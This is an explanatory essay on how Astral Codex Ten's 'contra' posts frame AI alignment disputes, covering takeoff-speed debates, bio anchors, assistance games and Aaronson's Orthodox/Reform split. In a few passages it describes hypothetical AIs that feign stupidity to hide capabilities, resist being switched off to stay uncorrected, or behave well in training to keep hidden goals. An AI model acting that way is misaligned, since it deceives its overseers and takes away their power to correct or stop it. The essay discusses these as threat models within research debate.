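# Do popular blogs turn AI alignment disagreements into contests between named people?

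## The people, the organisations and the disputes

Astral Codex Ten is a blog by Scott Alexander, the pseudonym of an American psychiatrist. In 2022 Alexander published a series of long posts there on disagreements among AI alignment researchers, who work on getting advanced AI systems to do what humans want. One was titled *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, and the other titles followed the same pattern of two surnames joined by "contra", Latin for "against", and then the subject. Whether that style helps an outsider follow the argument or distracts from it depends partly on what the argument was and how much of it the surnames convey.

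### The blog and its readers

Alexander previously wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and posted as "Yvain" on LessWrong, a community blog about clear thinking where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Scott Alexander* lists his speciality as treatment-resistant depression, so he comes to alignment as an interested reader rather than a researcher. Many posts on Astral Codex Ten concern AI, but Alexander introduces the blog with the Sanskrit word *ṛta*, which dictionaries translate as "truth" and which he connects with rationality, art and order.

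Alexander's core readers come from the "rationalist" community around LessWrong. He joined it in 2008, a few months before the first of the debates below, and followed that debate along with thousands of other blog readers. His 2022 posts are written for a wider audience. He explains the community's old jokes, restates economic claims in terms of GDP, and makes up a story about Elon Musk's brain to illustrate how an AI might improve itself. People who already knew the arguments would not need this help. Many of the other readers will probably never read another account of the dispute, so the framing of these posts matters more than the framing of the chat logs they are based on.

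### The researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began working on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI long before the subject was respectable. According to MIRI's summary of his views, by late 2021 he thought that the field had made almost no progress on the alignment problem and that he had no promising ideas for research that would change this.

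Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021. He contributed there to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and later worked for the US government's AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He says his main job is now executive director of ARC and that he also advises the government centre. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation says he sits on its Safety and Security Committee and observes the company's board without a vote. It also says that, as a government adviser, he recuses himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all evaluations of models.

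*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, among its participants. In a document that he and Yudkowsky annotated together, Ngo began by observing that chess, Go and protein folding had all needed much less general programs than people had expected. He expected this to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research. He also saw a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence, where Yudkowsky saw a gap.

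In 2021, Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Her part in the dispute came from "biological anchors", a method of forecasting when AI will match people by estimating how much computation brains and evolution have used. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* page now lists her among the technical staff of the organisation, which tests what AI systems can do. She works there on the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

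The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in 2008. He expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, and wrote a book about what a society of them would be like. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, and Astral Codex Ten presents Christiano as having taken over Hanson's side of the argument.

### Alignment and cruxes

Christiano deliberately defines alignment narrowly. He calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By analogy, a human assistant who buys you apples, believing you like them, is aligned with you even if you prefer oranges, because the assistant is wrong about your tastes but is still trying to do what you want. Other researchers use the word more broadly, to include finding out what people value or protecting those values from manipulation. One of them objected that the narrow usage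 implies that these other problems are less urgent.

Prosaic alignment is the attempt to make AI safe using methods that work on systems built much like today's. Christiano argued for it in 2016 because he thought people might build human-level AI without any new insight into how intelligence works. In that case, researchers could start working on safety immediately, because waiting would teach them little they needed. Some researchers at MIRI thought the project was probably hopeless and that safety would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence than anyone had. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, because you have to rule out every possible attempt. He added that if the pessimists were right, it would be extremely useful to know, because the world would then have to rely on coordination between developers.

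A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the larger question. Suppose a couple are arguing about whether to drive to a wedding or take the train. One of them wants to drive because he believes the last train home leaves before the speeches end. If he would happily take the train after learning that there is one at midnight, the time of the last train is his crux. They may also argue about the price of petrol, but if neither would change their mind over it, it is not a crux for either of them. In a longer dispute, it can take a lot of work to tell which claims are cruxes.

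### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and "fast" and "slow" describe how abrupt the change is. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts, he defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. It is difficult to say when a takeoff starts and ends.

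Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replaced definitions based on elapsed time with a measurement that anybody could in principle make. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. In a slow takeoff, the world economy therefore goes through a period of growth that is already extreme by historical standards before growth becomes even faster.

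The word "complete" matters because, without the requirement that the four-year doubling finish first, nearly every sudden leap would count as gradual. If world output starts at 100, reaches 200 over four years, and some time later doubles again within a year, takeoff was slow. If it instead rises to 109 over three years and then to 218 in the fourth, takeoff was fast, even though output more than doubled over the four years.

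Yudkowsky was willing to argue on these terms, on one condition. In the exchange published by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said he expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone, so there might be no economy left to measure. But if an AI's conversion of the solar system to its own purposes counted as output, he was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come first. On this point, the two men were debating a question that has an answer and can be stated without naming either of them.

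Their reasons for expecting different answers are harder to summarise. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI will come before the powerful one, and that this version will have almost as large an effect on the world. Yudkowsky accepted the first claim as true in some sense but disputed the second. He argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. If it did, there should be an older company that was founded on nearly all of the ideas behind Amazon and is worth a tenth as much today, and he could not think of one. The second claim looks like a reasonable candidate for a crux of their disagreement.

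"Slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense is a confusing term, because it means that AI transforms the world before anyone has built a superintelligence. He pointed out himself that this means a larger impact, sooner. Yudkowsky called this description disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to arrive later, counting from the present day. Cotra has since tried another measure in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. On the fast view, AI improves its own software to a vastly superhuman level within months, then delivers centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs automated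 factories and chip-making, so everything takes longer, but still only a few years. She suspects that many people who are unworried about AI expect no takeoff at all.

She thinks many other disagreements depend on this one quantity. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country can probably impose its will on the others. If it does not, most of the usual politics still applies.

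Christiano's position has always been less simple than the label "gradualist" suggests. Even in 2022 he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, as Astral Codex Ten noted, and Alexander admitted that he had not realised this until he talked to Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. If the resulting feedback is strong enough, the six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He gave no forecast of world output, so he has not formally changed sides. But an explosion on that schedule would leave very little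 room for a complete four-year doubling of world output beforehand, so a reader who learned in 2022 to associate Christiano with gradual takeoff would now have a badly outdated picture of his views.

### From 2008 to 2022

The public argument began in 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades and no single turning point. Yudkowsky expected the decisive period to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one started counting.

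Christiano published his essay on 24 February 2018. He used some of Hanson's old arguments, without the uploaded brains, and added his own. He wrote at the time that he did not feel he understood the case for a fast takeoff. He suspected that his list of arguments for it left out the main ones or stated them badly.

The MIRI conversations followed in the autumn of 2021. They were written chatroom debates held between 5 September and 27 November, and MIRI deliberately published the logs raw. In the opening part, Yudkowsky mainly debated Ngo. They argued about "pivotal acts", actions that would stop any later AI from destroying the world, and about whether a system that could carry one out could be safe. Christiano took over for the middle part. On 14 September Yudkowsky had gone through the 2018 essay passage by passage, typing his objections as he read. The two then debated live and spent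 most of the session trying to find exactly where they differed. The remaining logs involved a wider range of people, including Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind. That October, Yudkowsky also wrote a fictional dialogue arguing against forecasts like Cotra's. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, replied in December that her report offered a soft upper bound on when human-level AI would arrive and made no claim to pinpoint a date.

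Alexander's series came out in 2022. In the takeoff post, he lists the earlier posts as "Yudkowsky Contra Ngo On Agents" and "Yudkowsky Contra Cotra On Biological Anchors", and he heads his account of the 2008 debate "Yudkowsky Contra Hanson". He acknowledges that the real story is scattered across several blog posts and chat logs, and says he will tell it as if it had all happened at once.

MIRI was already using surnames in the titles of its logs before Alexander did, as in "Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty" and "Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress". Alexander replaced "and" with "contra" and cut the names to two per title, with Yudkowsky always first. Objections to naming people therefore apply to the researchers as well as to Alexander, but only he is responsible for "contra".

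### The charge and the reply

Critics say that titles of this kind present a dispute about technology as a contest between people or organisations and draw attention to who is winning. They have mostly criticised similar framings elsewhere, not Alexander's posts.

Defenders answer that a label such as "Christiano's view" is shorthand for a set of assumptions and methods that belong together, and that outsiders could not follow the dispute without one. They say a list of claims would lose the connections between them, for example between expecting a gradual takeoff and thinking prosaic alignment is worth the effort.

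## What the Astral Codex Ten posts say

Critics and defenders could both quote the April 2022 takeoff post. Its headings and jokes would suit a sports report, but Alexander spends most of the long post on the arguments and often says which ones he believes.

### The language of a match

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that, for transhumanists, the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is as iconic as Lincoln-Douglas or the Scopes trial. Many people remember those events as duels between famous speakers and would struggle to repeat an argument from either. He then describes a "gradualist torch" passing from Hanson to Christiano. His headings include "The Wimbledon Of Reference Class Tennis" and "And The Winner Is…". He calls the early written exchanges potshots, and when Yudkowsky and Christiano meet in a chatroom, he is disappointed because they were on their best behaviour and therefore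 boring. He also mentions that Christiano and Cotra are married, which has no bearing on their arguments.

Some of this is less partisan than it sounds. "Reference class tennis" is an old rationalist joke about people who argue by hitting analogies back and forth. One player says AI will be slow because it is an invention like the computer, and the other says it will be fast because it is an invention like the atomic bomb. Alexander's imaginary rally ends with the claim that AI is slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle. He complains that AI can be compared with so many things that anyone can get the answer they want, and he thinks both men sometimes do this.

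The post declares the winner to be "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". This verdict describes the audience's views, because it means that a forecasting site and a reader survey favored Christiano after the debate but had moved toward Yudkowsky. Alexander then gives the last word to a commenter called Raemon, who argues that Christiano's future is no rosier than Yudkowsky's. Raemon says that in a slow takeoff the world may change too much for any careful plan to survive, and that dull machine-learning systems could kill everyone before a superintelligence exists. Alexander concludes that people should prepare for both cases, which is good advice regardless of who won the debate.

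The torch image does more harm, because a torch is something you either hold or don't. Alexander mentions Christiano's one-in-three odds of a fast takeoff only in brackets after the image, where he calls holding the torch a relative position. On those odds, a fast takeoff would surprise Christiano about as much as rolling a one or a two with a die. Yet Alexander writes the rest of the post as if Christiano expected gradual progress and Yudkowsky sudden progress. He never mentions the odds again, even where they would help. The forecast behind "Paul absolutely" gave Christiano's version of takeoff a 69% chance, almost exactly what Christiano gave it himself. A reader who skipped the brackets would think that a fast takeoff would refute Christiano, and would miss that anyone with his odds has good reason to prepare for one.

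### Precursors and thresholds

Alexander presents Christiano's claim that slightly worse versions come first as common sense, and then as the lesson of history. He includes a graph of British GDP that curves smoothly through the Industrial Revolution, and he points to similar graphs for individual technologies.

He also explains why an outsider should care. In a slow takeoff, people see the danger coming. They can test AIs slightly below human level and get governments involved, but the outcome depends on ordinary political and economic competition, and nobody controls it. In a fast takeoff, people get little warning, and researchers need to have the theory of alignment ready without having tested it. But whoever builds the first such AI controls the whole process. So the slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should work on steering governments and companies, and the less on getting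 every technical detail right in advance.

Yudkowsky replies that progress can be smooth on some graph and still be sudden in the ways that people care about. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, everything in society changes.

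Two of Yudkowsky's objections to the GDP test are that regulation and deception could keep AI progress out of the statistics. If governments take years to allow self-driving cars on the road, the cars may work before the world ends without ever raising GDP, whereas a dangerous AI wouldn't need permission. An AI might also hide its abilities. Suppose it has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months, and needs 800 to build a weapon that would kill everyone. Its best plan is to look stupid for the year it takes to get there. In both cases, Christiano could be right about the underlying progress, and economic statistics would still show nothing until it was too late. Alexander helpfully separates such reasons to distrust the measurement from reasons to distrust the theory.

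Yudkowsky distrusts the theory as well. He argues that a country either has an atomic bomb or doesn't, and that no slightly worse atomic bomb came first. The Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly, rather than quadrupling the wingspan of one that had failed. Likewise, he expects transformative AI to come when someone discovers how to make machines truly intelligent, not from enlarging GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

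### Chimps and humans

The threshold Yudkowsky mentions most is between chimpanzees and humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with little effect, then roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who developed language, mathematics and spaceships. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as GPT-2. Perhaps most increases of that size will bring modest improvements, and one will produce a model that conquers the world.

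Alexander tries to convert the gap between chimps and humans into a length of time in AI development. About seven million years of intermediate steps separate chimps from humans, which is 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period, where he starts counting. The same share of the history of AI, which he starts in 1955, is about one year. A chimp-level AI probably could not double the world economy, so a one-year gap would count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's own test. Alexander rightly calls the comparison forced, since there is no reason for AI and evolution to progress at proportional rates.

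Christiano admits that the example is awkward for him, but answers that chimps did not evolve under much pressure to be good at technology or science. An ability that nothing selects for can improve very suddenly, because easy improvements have gone unused. AI companies, he argues, will select for usefulness from the beginning and make the easy improvements as they go. Alexander compares the chimps to a company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. On the day it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, which is possible only because the company had ignored profit for years.

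Yudkowsky agrees that the curve should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming at general ability, and he describes the AIs of the time as broad but shallow. But he does not accept that this makes a useful forerunner the most likely outcome. For the rest, he refers to his 2013 essay *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he argued that analogies pointed in too many directions and that people should reason about how a self-improving AI would work.

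Alexander says Christiano convinced him that the chimp comparison deserves little weight. He remarks that somebody who wants to avoid analogies should stop using this one, which Yudkowsky brings up quite a lot. Christiano's answer seems good against this example but works less well against the atomic bomb, which was a sudden leap even though weapon-makers had been trying to get bigger explosions for centuries.

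### Self-improvement

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky most wants the argument to reach the point where an AI is better than people at AI research and can produce a better AI, which can do the same again. In the 2013 essay, Yudkowsky puts this point to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue even after superintelligence. Minds running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If designing the next generation of chips takes us a year and a half of thinking, it would take them about 47 seconds. Alexander misplaces a decimal point and gives a figure ten times longer, and he adds that at such speeds something other than thinking would set the limit. Past growth rates came from human researchers working at human speed, so it is risky to extend them to a time when the researchers are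 no longer human.

Christiano replies that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. He expects growth to accelerate, perhaps enormously, but to pass through intermediate speeds first.

Yudkowsky objects that a small, smooth change in how well AIs improve themselves could produce a huge change in what happens, and he compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction's multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If it starts with 1,000 fissions and the factor is 0.999, about 368 are left after 1,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, a fifth of a percent higher, there are about 2,717. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has died out and the second has reached 22 million.

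In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says this confused him. He argues that nothing in the AI case corresponds to the loss of neutrons, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already above the line. But his own story about Elon Musk, a few lines later, seems to supply a counterpart. Musk, with a computer for a brain, takes a year to find a breakthrough that raises his IQ by one point. The second breakthrough may take longer, because he has used up the easiest one, or less time, because he is now slightly cleverer. If the growing difficulty outweighs the added cleverness, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the process dies away. Otherwise, it takes off. Christiano's essay also mentions systems that make a few improvements and then fizzle out.

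The reactor comparison is therefore better than Alexander allows, though it doesn't fully support Yudkowsky's argument. With a factor of 1.001, the reaction takes almost 700 generations to double, and a round of AI research takes far longer than a fission. The comparison makes it plausible that crossing the line matters a great deal, but it gives no reason to think that the crossing takes five days rather than five years, which is what the two men disagree about. To argue for the faster timeline, Yudkowsky relies on evolution again. Humans went from mediocre at improving their own thinking to barely able to build AI in 10,000 years, a very short time by evolutionary standards, and he translates this into about a month of AI development. Christiano could answer much as he did about the chimps.

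Alexander then guesses how each man would continue the argument. He thinks Christiano would say that people and machines produce AI research together. Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, was already helping researchers a little. As the machines improve, each breakthrough needs less human labour, and by the time it needs only 0.001 hours, going to zero makes little difference. Alexander gives Yudkowsky two possible replies and rejects both. The first is that perhaps no AI can do two thirds of groundbreaking research without being able to do all of it. Alexander bets that in some laboratories interns do much of the work and still need the brilliant professor for the rest. The second is that AI may pass through the intermediate levels in hours or days. Alexander objects that Codex had probably made research a bit easier already, and superintelligence was clearly not a few days away. He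 says that someone who has walked across a gently sloping plateau for a thousand miles needs quite a lot of evidence to believe in an enormous cliff just out of sight, even after meeting three smaller cliffs along the way.

Alexander clearly labels these as guesses, but by this point "Paul" and "Eliezer" have become characters in his own reasoning. A reader in a hurry could credit the real Yudkowsky with a claim that Alexander made up for him about how much research a partly general AI can do. The passage also comes closest in the post to judging the arguments on their merits, and it mostly favours Christiano, but none of that reasoning appears under the heading where readers would expect to find a winner.

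### Looking for something to measure

In the chatroom debate, Christiano expected the world to get "pretty crazy" before true superintelligence, and Yudkowsky wanted him to say what this meant precisely enough to disagree with. They then discussed a world in which investors had put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI. Christiano thought that world would have fewer surprises like AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that leapt past earlier Go programs, because more people would be working to fill the gaps. Yudkowsky mildly doubted that investors would spend that much, because he expected regulators to get in the way. Alexander did not think their disagreement depended on this point.

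They then looked for predictions about the next five years that they disagreed on and had trouble finding any, because Yudkowsky also expected steady growth until everyone died. It took them another three months to find something to bet on, a result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander treats this difficulty as a joke, but probably the most important thing an outsider could learn from the meeting is that the two theories hardly differed in anything people could check in time to act on it.

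The clearest statement of the problem comes from a discussion in the comments. Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a standard set of texts. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that no one could have known in advance, from the scores alone, at which score a model would become useful. Alexander gives an example in which the score falls by one point a year, and AIs are useless at 80 but able to take over the world at 79. The score would change gradually, but what the AIs could do would change suddenly.

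Yudkowsky called it a shell game to point at smooth trend lines and then promise smooth abilities. He said we might know where on the lines the jumps come if we had watched the same thing happen on a few other planets, but we have not. Christiano answered that he was happy to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark in use. If Yudkowsky disliked those, he could propose another measure, and if he could not, Christiano was sceptical. Alexander thinks Gwern's first point, that a continuing trend is itself important news, is good but doesn't address the question. He suspects Christiano simply finds it unbelievable that AI could have no meaningful effects that follow a gradual pattern. By this stage the debate involves five people and is about what to measure, neither of which the title suggests.

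### Ngo, Cotra and Russell

The post on Yudkowsky and Ngo, from January 2022, has a more theatrical opening. In the audio version (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), it begins with a well-funded field whose members all report slow but encouraging progress, and with Yudkowsky "having none of this". In passages reprinted under *Eliezer*, an entry in an unofficial index to the blog, Alexander describes him as flitting around like Cassandra, insisting that everyone's plans will fail, and as having lost most of his "persuasion rolls", a term from role-playing games. Although the post has "contra" in its title, it later explains that both men think AIs are likely to malfunction catastrophically, perhaps in ways that destroy the world, unless somebody specifically programs them not to. Alexander traces this to a shared suspicion of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns chess, for example,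 by trying to raise a number that goes up whenever it wins.

Alexander's next post, *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (February 2022), takes its name from the method, and its subtitle plays on the title of Yudkowsky's attack, "The Trick That Never Works". In the introduction, Alexander still describes the subject as "Yudkowsky contra Cotra", but says that readers first need to know what Cotra is talking about.

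Yudkowsky's main example is Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that computers would match the human brain's processing power by 2010 and that human-level AI would follow. Computers reached that processing power two years early, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra could reply that Moravec forgot how much computation it takes to train a program. Yudkowsky thinks the mistake was deeper, since nobody knew how the brain's use of computation related to a machine's. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year engineers learned to supply 20 watts. He adds that Cotra's model assumes algorithms improve at a steady rate, halving the computation needed every two or three years, and so leaves out switches to completely different methods. On that assumption, he says, 2006 techniques should have played professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's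 computing power.

In *Eliezer*, Alexander finds these two arguments the most persuasive. He is less impressed by "Platt's Law", which holds that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report fits the law by pointing to 2052, but Alexander calls the argument "kind of a low blow". He uses the boxing term to mark a weak argument by Yudkowsky, whose name always comes first.

Yudkowsky had already personalised the dispute before Alexander wrote about it. His attack is a dialogue between himself and a character called "OpenPhil". At one point he leaves the character's line blank and notes that he cannot predict what they would say. Alexander follows his summary with replies from real people, including the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued that growth in hardware had driven more of the progress in AI than growth in human labour. Shulman had links to both Open Philanthropy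 and MIRI, so it is hard to assign him to either side.

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Alexander sets MIRI against the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. "Deference" here means an AI giving way to people. Russell's proposal, the assistance game, is to build an AI that aims at whatever a person wants but isn't told what that is and has to work it out from what the person does. Suppose a babysitting robot is meant to take the children to the park on Saturdays, but the park is on fire and their mother is barricading the door. The robot should conclude that she does not want them to go.

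An AI like this ought to let people switch it off. Suppose it thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer screams and lunges for the switch, which rules out blue. If the AI picks one of the other two, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want, which is better by the AI's own standards as long as their goals and the AI's overlap by at least half. With a million possibilities left instead of two, a tiny overlap would be enough.

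MIRI pointed out that the AI could instead refuse to be switched off, find out whatever it still does not know, and then act. In Alexander's version, the AI is set on making paperclips and only wants to know people's favourite colour for them. It asks, and once it hears "red" it has no uncertainty left to keep it cautious, so it kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips.

Russell objected that an AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had initially given the truth a probability of zero. If it ended up 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would stop learning once more evidence was not worth gathering, even if it was still uncertain, and that it could predict that point and defend itself in advance. He also expected any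 rule that people currently know how to write to leave the AI far from human values at that point.

Alexander prints these replies and says he is not comfortable judging between two people who know so much more than he does. He does say what he thinks the crux is, which is whether the AI could end up with a wrong picture of human wishes that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's argument makes sense if it could, and Russell's does if it could not. The post names people and organisations throughout, but it still leaves the reader with a single question to think about.

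### Is there a "MIRI versus OpenAI"?

The two posts where you would most expect a contest between named people do not contain one. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, from August 2022, Alexander asks why people who fear AI are so friendly with the companies building it. He imagines Exxon and Greenpeace going to the same parties. He describes the two sides, "capabilities companies" and "the alignment community", as allies, and never mentions MIRI or Yudkowsky.

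He also thinks they should probably stay allies. People worried about safety helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those three, because they are the ones that can be shamed. The lead would then pass to companies that care less. He asks whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using dates he admits are made up. The competition that worries Alexander in this post is the real race between developers.

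The second post, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, appeared in early 2023. OpenAI had promised to be more careful as its systems became more dangerous, and Alexander compared this to ExxonMobil promising to act on climate change once it became a real threat. The opponents are OpenAI and "doomers", and again he does not name MIRI. The doomers argue that harmless chatbots "burn timeline". Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave eight years for alignment research instead of twenty.

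OpenAI answered that society adjusts better to a gradual transition. Alexander thought this would justify releasing one system and then waiting, which OpenAI was not doing, so he put together three stronger arguments for continuing. He says he had not asked the company.

The first argument is about racing. If the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones, they can use that lead only once, and it is better to use it just before AI becomes dangerous, when there is something worth studying. The second argument is about computing power. If researchers find the efficient algorithms now, later progress will depend on buying enormous computers, which is slow and easy to notice. Otherwise, an AI with an IQ of 200 might find those algorithms and reach 1,000 before anyone realised. The third argument is that a frightening accident could unite the world against the danger, and that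 this would be more useful five years before superintelligence than five months before.

Alexander doubts all three arguments. OpenAI had not kept its leads for more than a few months, alignment researchers told him they already had all the work they could handle, and the plan depends on companies and governments behaving well later. The argument about computing power concerns how abrupt takeoff will be, as did the April 2022 post, but here he explains it without mentioning Christiano or Yudkowsky.

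This post is also angrier than anything in the one on takeoff. Alexander says that the founding of OpenAI murdered the plan to avoid a race and danced on its grave. He wonders whether its leaders are just the sort of people who do such things, and he compares liking them to having liked the people at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud. Their character is relevant because he is asking whether to believe a promise. Still, this is the more hostile post even though its title has no "contra" and no second name, so titles are a poor measure of how combative Alexander's posts are.

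MIRI does appear as one side of a dispute in 2025, when Astral Codex Ten reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The other side is a group Alexander calls "incrementalists", who think a moderate tone keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messages and might respond to a blunt one. Alexander says both sides honestly believe their positions and that each, by coincidence, also thinks its own message is better public relations.

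### Posts named after ideas

Alexander has also written about alignment without setting two people against each other. One example is his 2022 post *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers: It's Not Funny If I Have To Explain It*. A mesa-optimizer is a system that pursues goals of its own as a result of training, and it is deceptively aligned if it behaves well so that training leaves those goals intact. Another post covers eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Readers can understand either problem without knowing any names, although the index entry *Eliezer* lists the mesa-optimizer post among those that mention him.

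Some cases are mixed. Another index entry, *Moore's Law*, lists "Davidson On Takeoff Speeds", which has the same subject as the Christiano post but names no opponent in its title. When Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast in February 2026, he called the post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and checked the forecast's inputs against data collected since.

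## The charge: names hide the question

Nobody on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum seems to have accused Alexander's "contra" posts of turning a technical question into a contest. People made that complaint about other writers, who had divided researchers into religious denominations, into camps A and B, or into "ethics" and "safety". Astral Codex Ten is a slightly different case, because those writers sorted a whole field into two groups, while Alexander mostly reports arguments that people actually had.

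The charge combines four complaints, and a reader could accept any one without the others. A name bundles together claims that may have little to do with each other. Naming two people suggests that everyone's views fall along a single line. A contest needs a winner, even when the evidence justifies only a small change in the odds. And once there are sides, people become loyal to them.

### Orthodox and Reform

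The fullest discussion followed *Reform AI Alignment*, a November 2022 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was halfway through a year of safety research at OpenAI. He was replying to people who call alignment an apocalyptic religion. If alignment is a religion, he wrote, it is now big enough to have denominations, and he named two after branches of Judaism. "Orthodox" is the original branch, epitomised by Yudkowsky and MIRI. "Reform" is newer, and he thought it included a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies. He listed eight differences between them and wrote "we" whenever he described Reform.

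| Subject | Orthodox view | Reform view |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the future | A few elite engineers, over the next decade or two | AI together with wars, politics and climate, which all affect who builds it |
| Public outreach | Of little use, because most people can't understand the issue | Close to a moral duty |
| Main danger | An AI that deceives people while pursuing strange goals of its own | Bad people with powerful AI, at least as much |
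| Research on existing systems | Of limited interest | One of the only ways to find out which safety ideas work |
| Takeoff | Hours or days from harmless-looking to murderous | A slow disaster that informed people see coming for decades |
| Pivotal acts | A serious option | Likely to backfire |
| Mainstream science | Too slow to help | An ally to win over |
| Power of pure intelligence | Enough to get hold of anything the AI needs | Limited without electricity, machinery and probably human helpers |

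Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who sided with the Orthodox, answered point by point in the comments. He thought the first four descriptions were lopsided but basically right, and the last four unfair. He said Yudkowsky had often mentioned takeoffs as long as six months, and Kokotajlo himself had been expecting a few months to a few years. He added that the Orthodox also worry that a pivotal act could go wrong, but think that without one somebody will eventually build a misaligned AI. They would love mainstream science to join in, but think it moves too slowly. Aaronson thanked him and called these corrections quibbles, since the two still agreed on what the main disagreements were. That seems a bit generous to the original list, which may have picked the right subjects but would have misled readers about what the Orthodox thought on half of them.

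### Eight claims under one name

A label like "Orthodox" makes it easy for people to accept or reject all eight claims together. One of Aaronson's commenters objected that the views on the list divide people within the real groups instead of separating the groups. For example, many people who don't think humanity is doomed are wary of public advocacy. Another reader scored himself as Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with six statements from one column and two from the other.

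Two self-scores can't show how opinion is distributed, but an argument by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy shows that someone can easily accept some of the claims without the others. She argues that if takeoff is slow, people will gradually put AI in charge of everything because it does the work better and more cheaply. There will be accidents, but people will patch the problems and forget them because carrying on is so profitable. Humanity will eventually face an AI civilisation that already runs all the machinery people need to survive, so it makes little difference whether a lone AI on a laptop could have taken over the world. Someone who finds this convincing is Reform about takeoff but Orthodox about the main danger.

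Other claims on the list are connected. Two commenters thought that takeoff was the important item and that much of the rest followed from it, since a sudden takeoff leaves no room for trial and error. But an outsider can't tell from a name which of the eight opinions support each other and which just happen to be popular with the same people.

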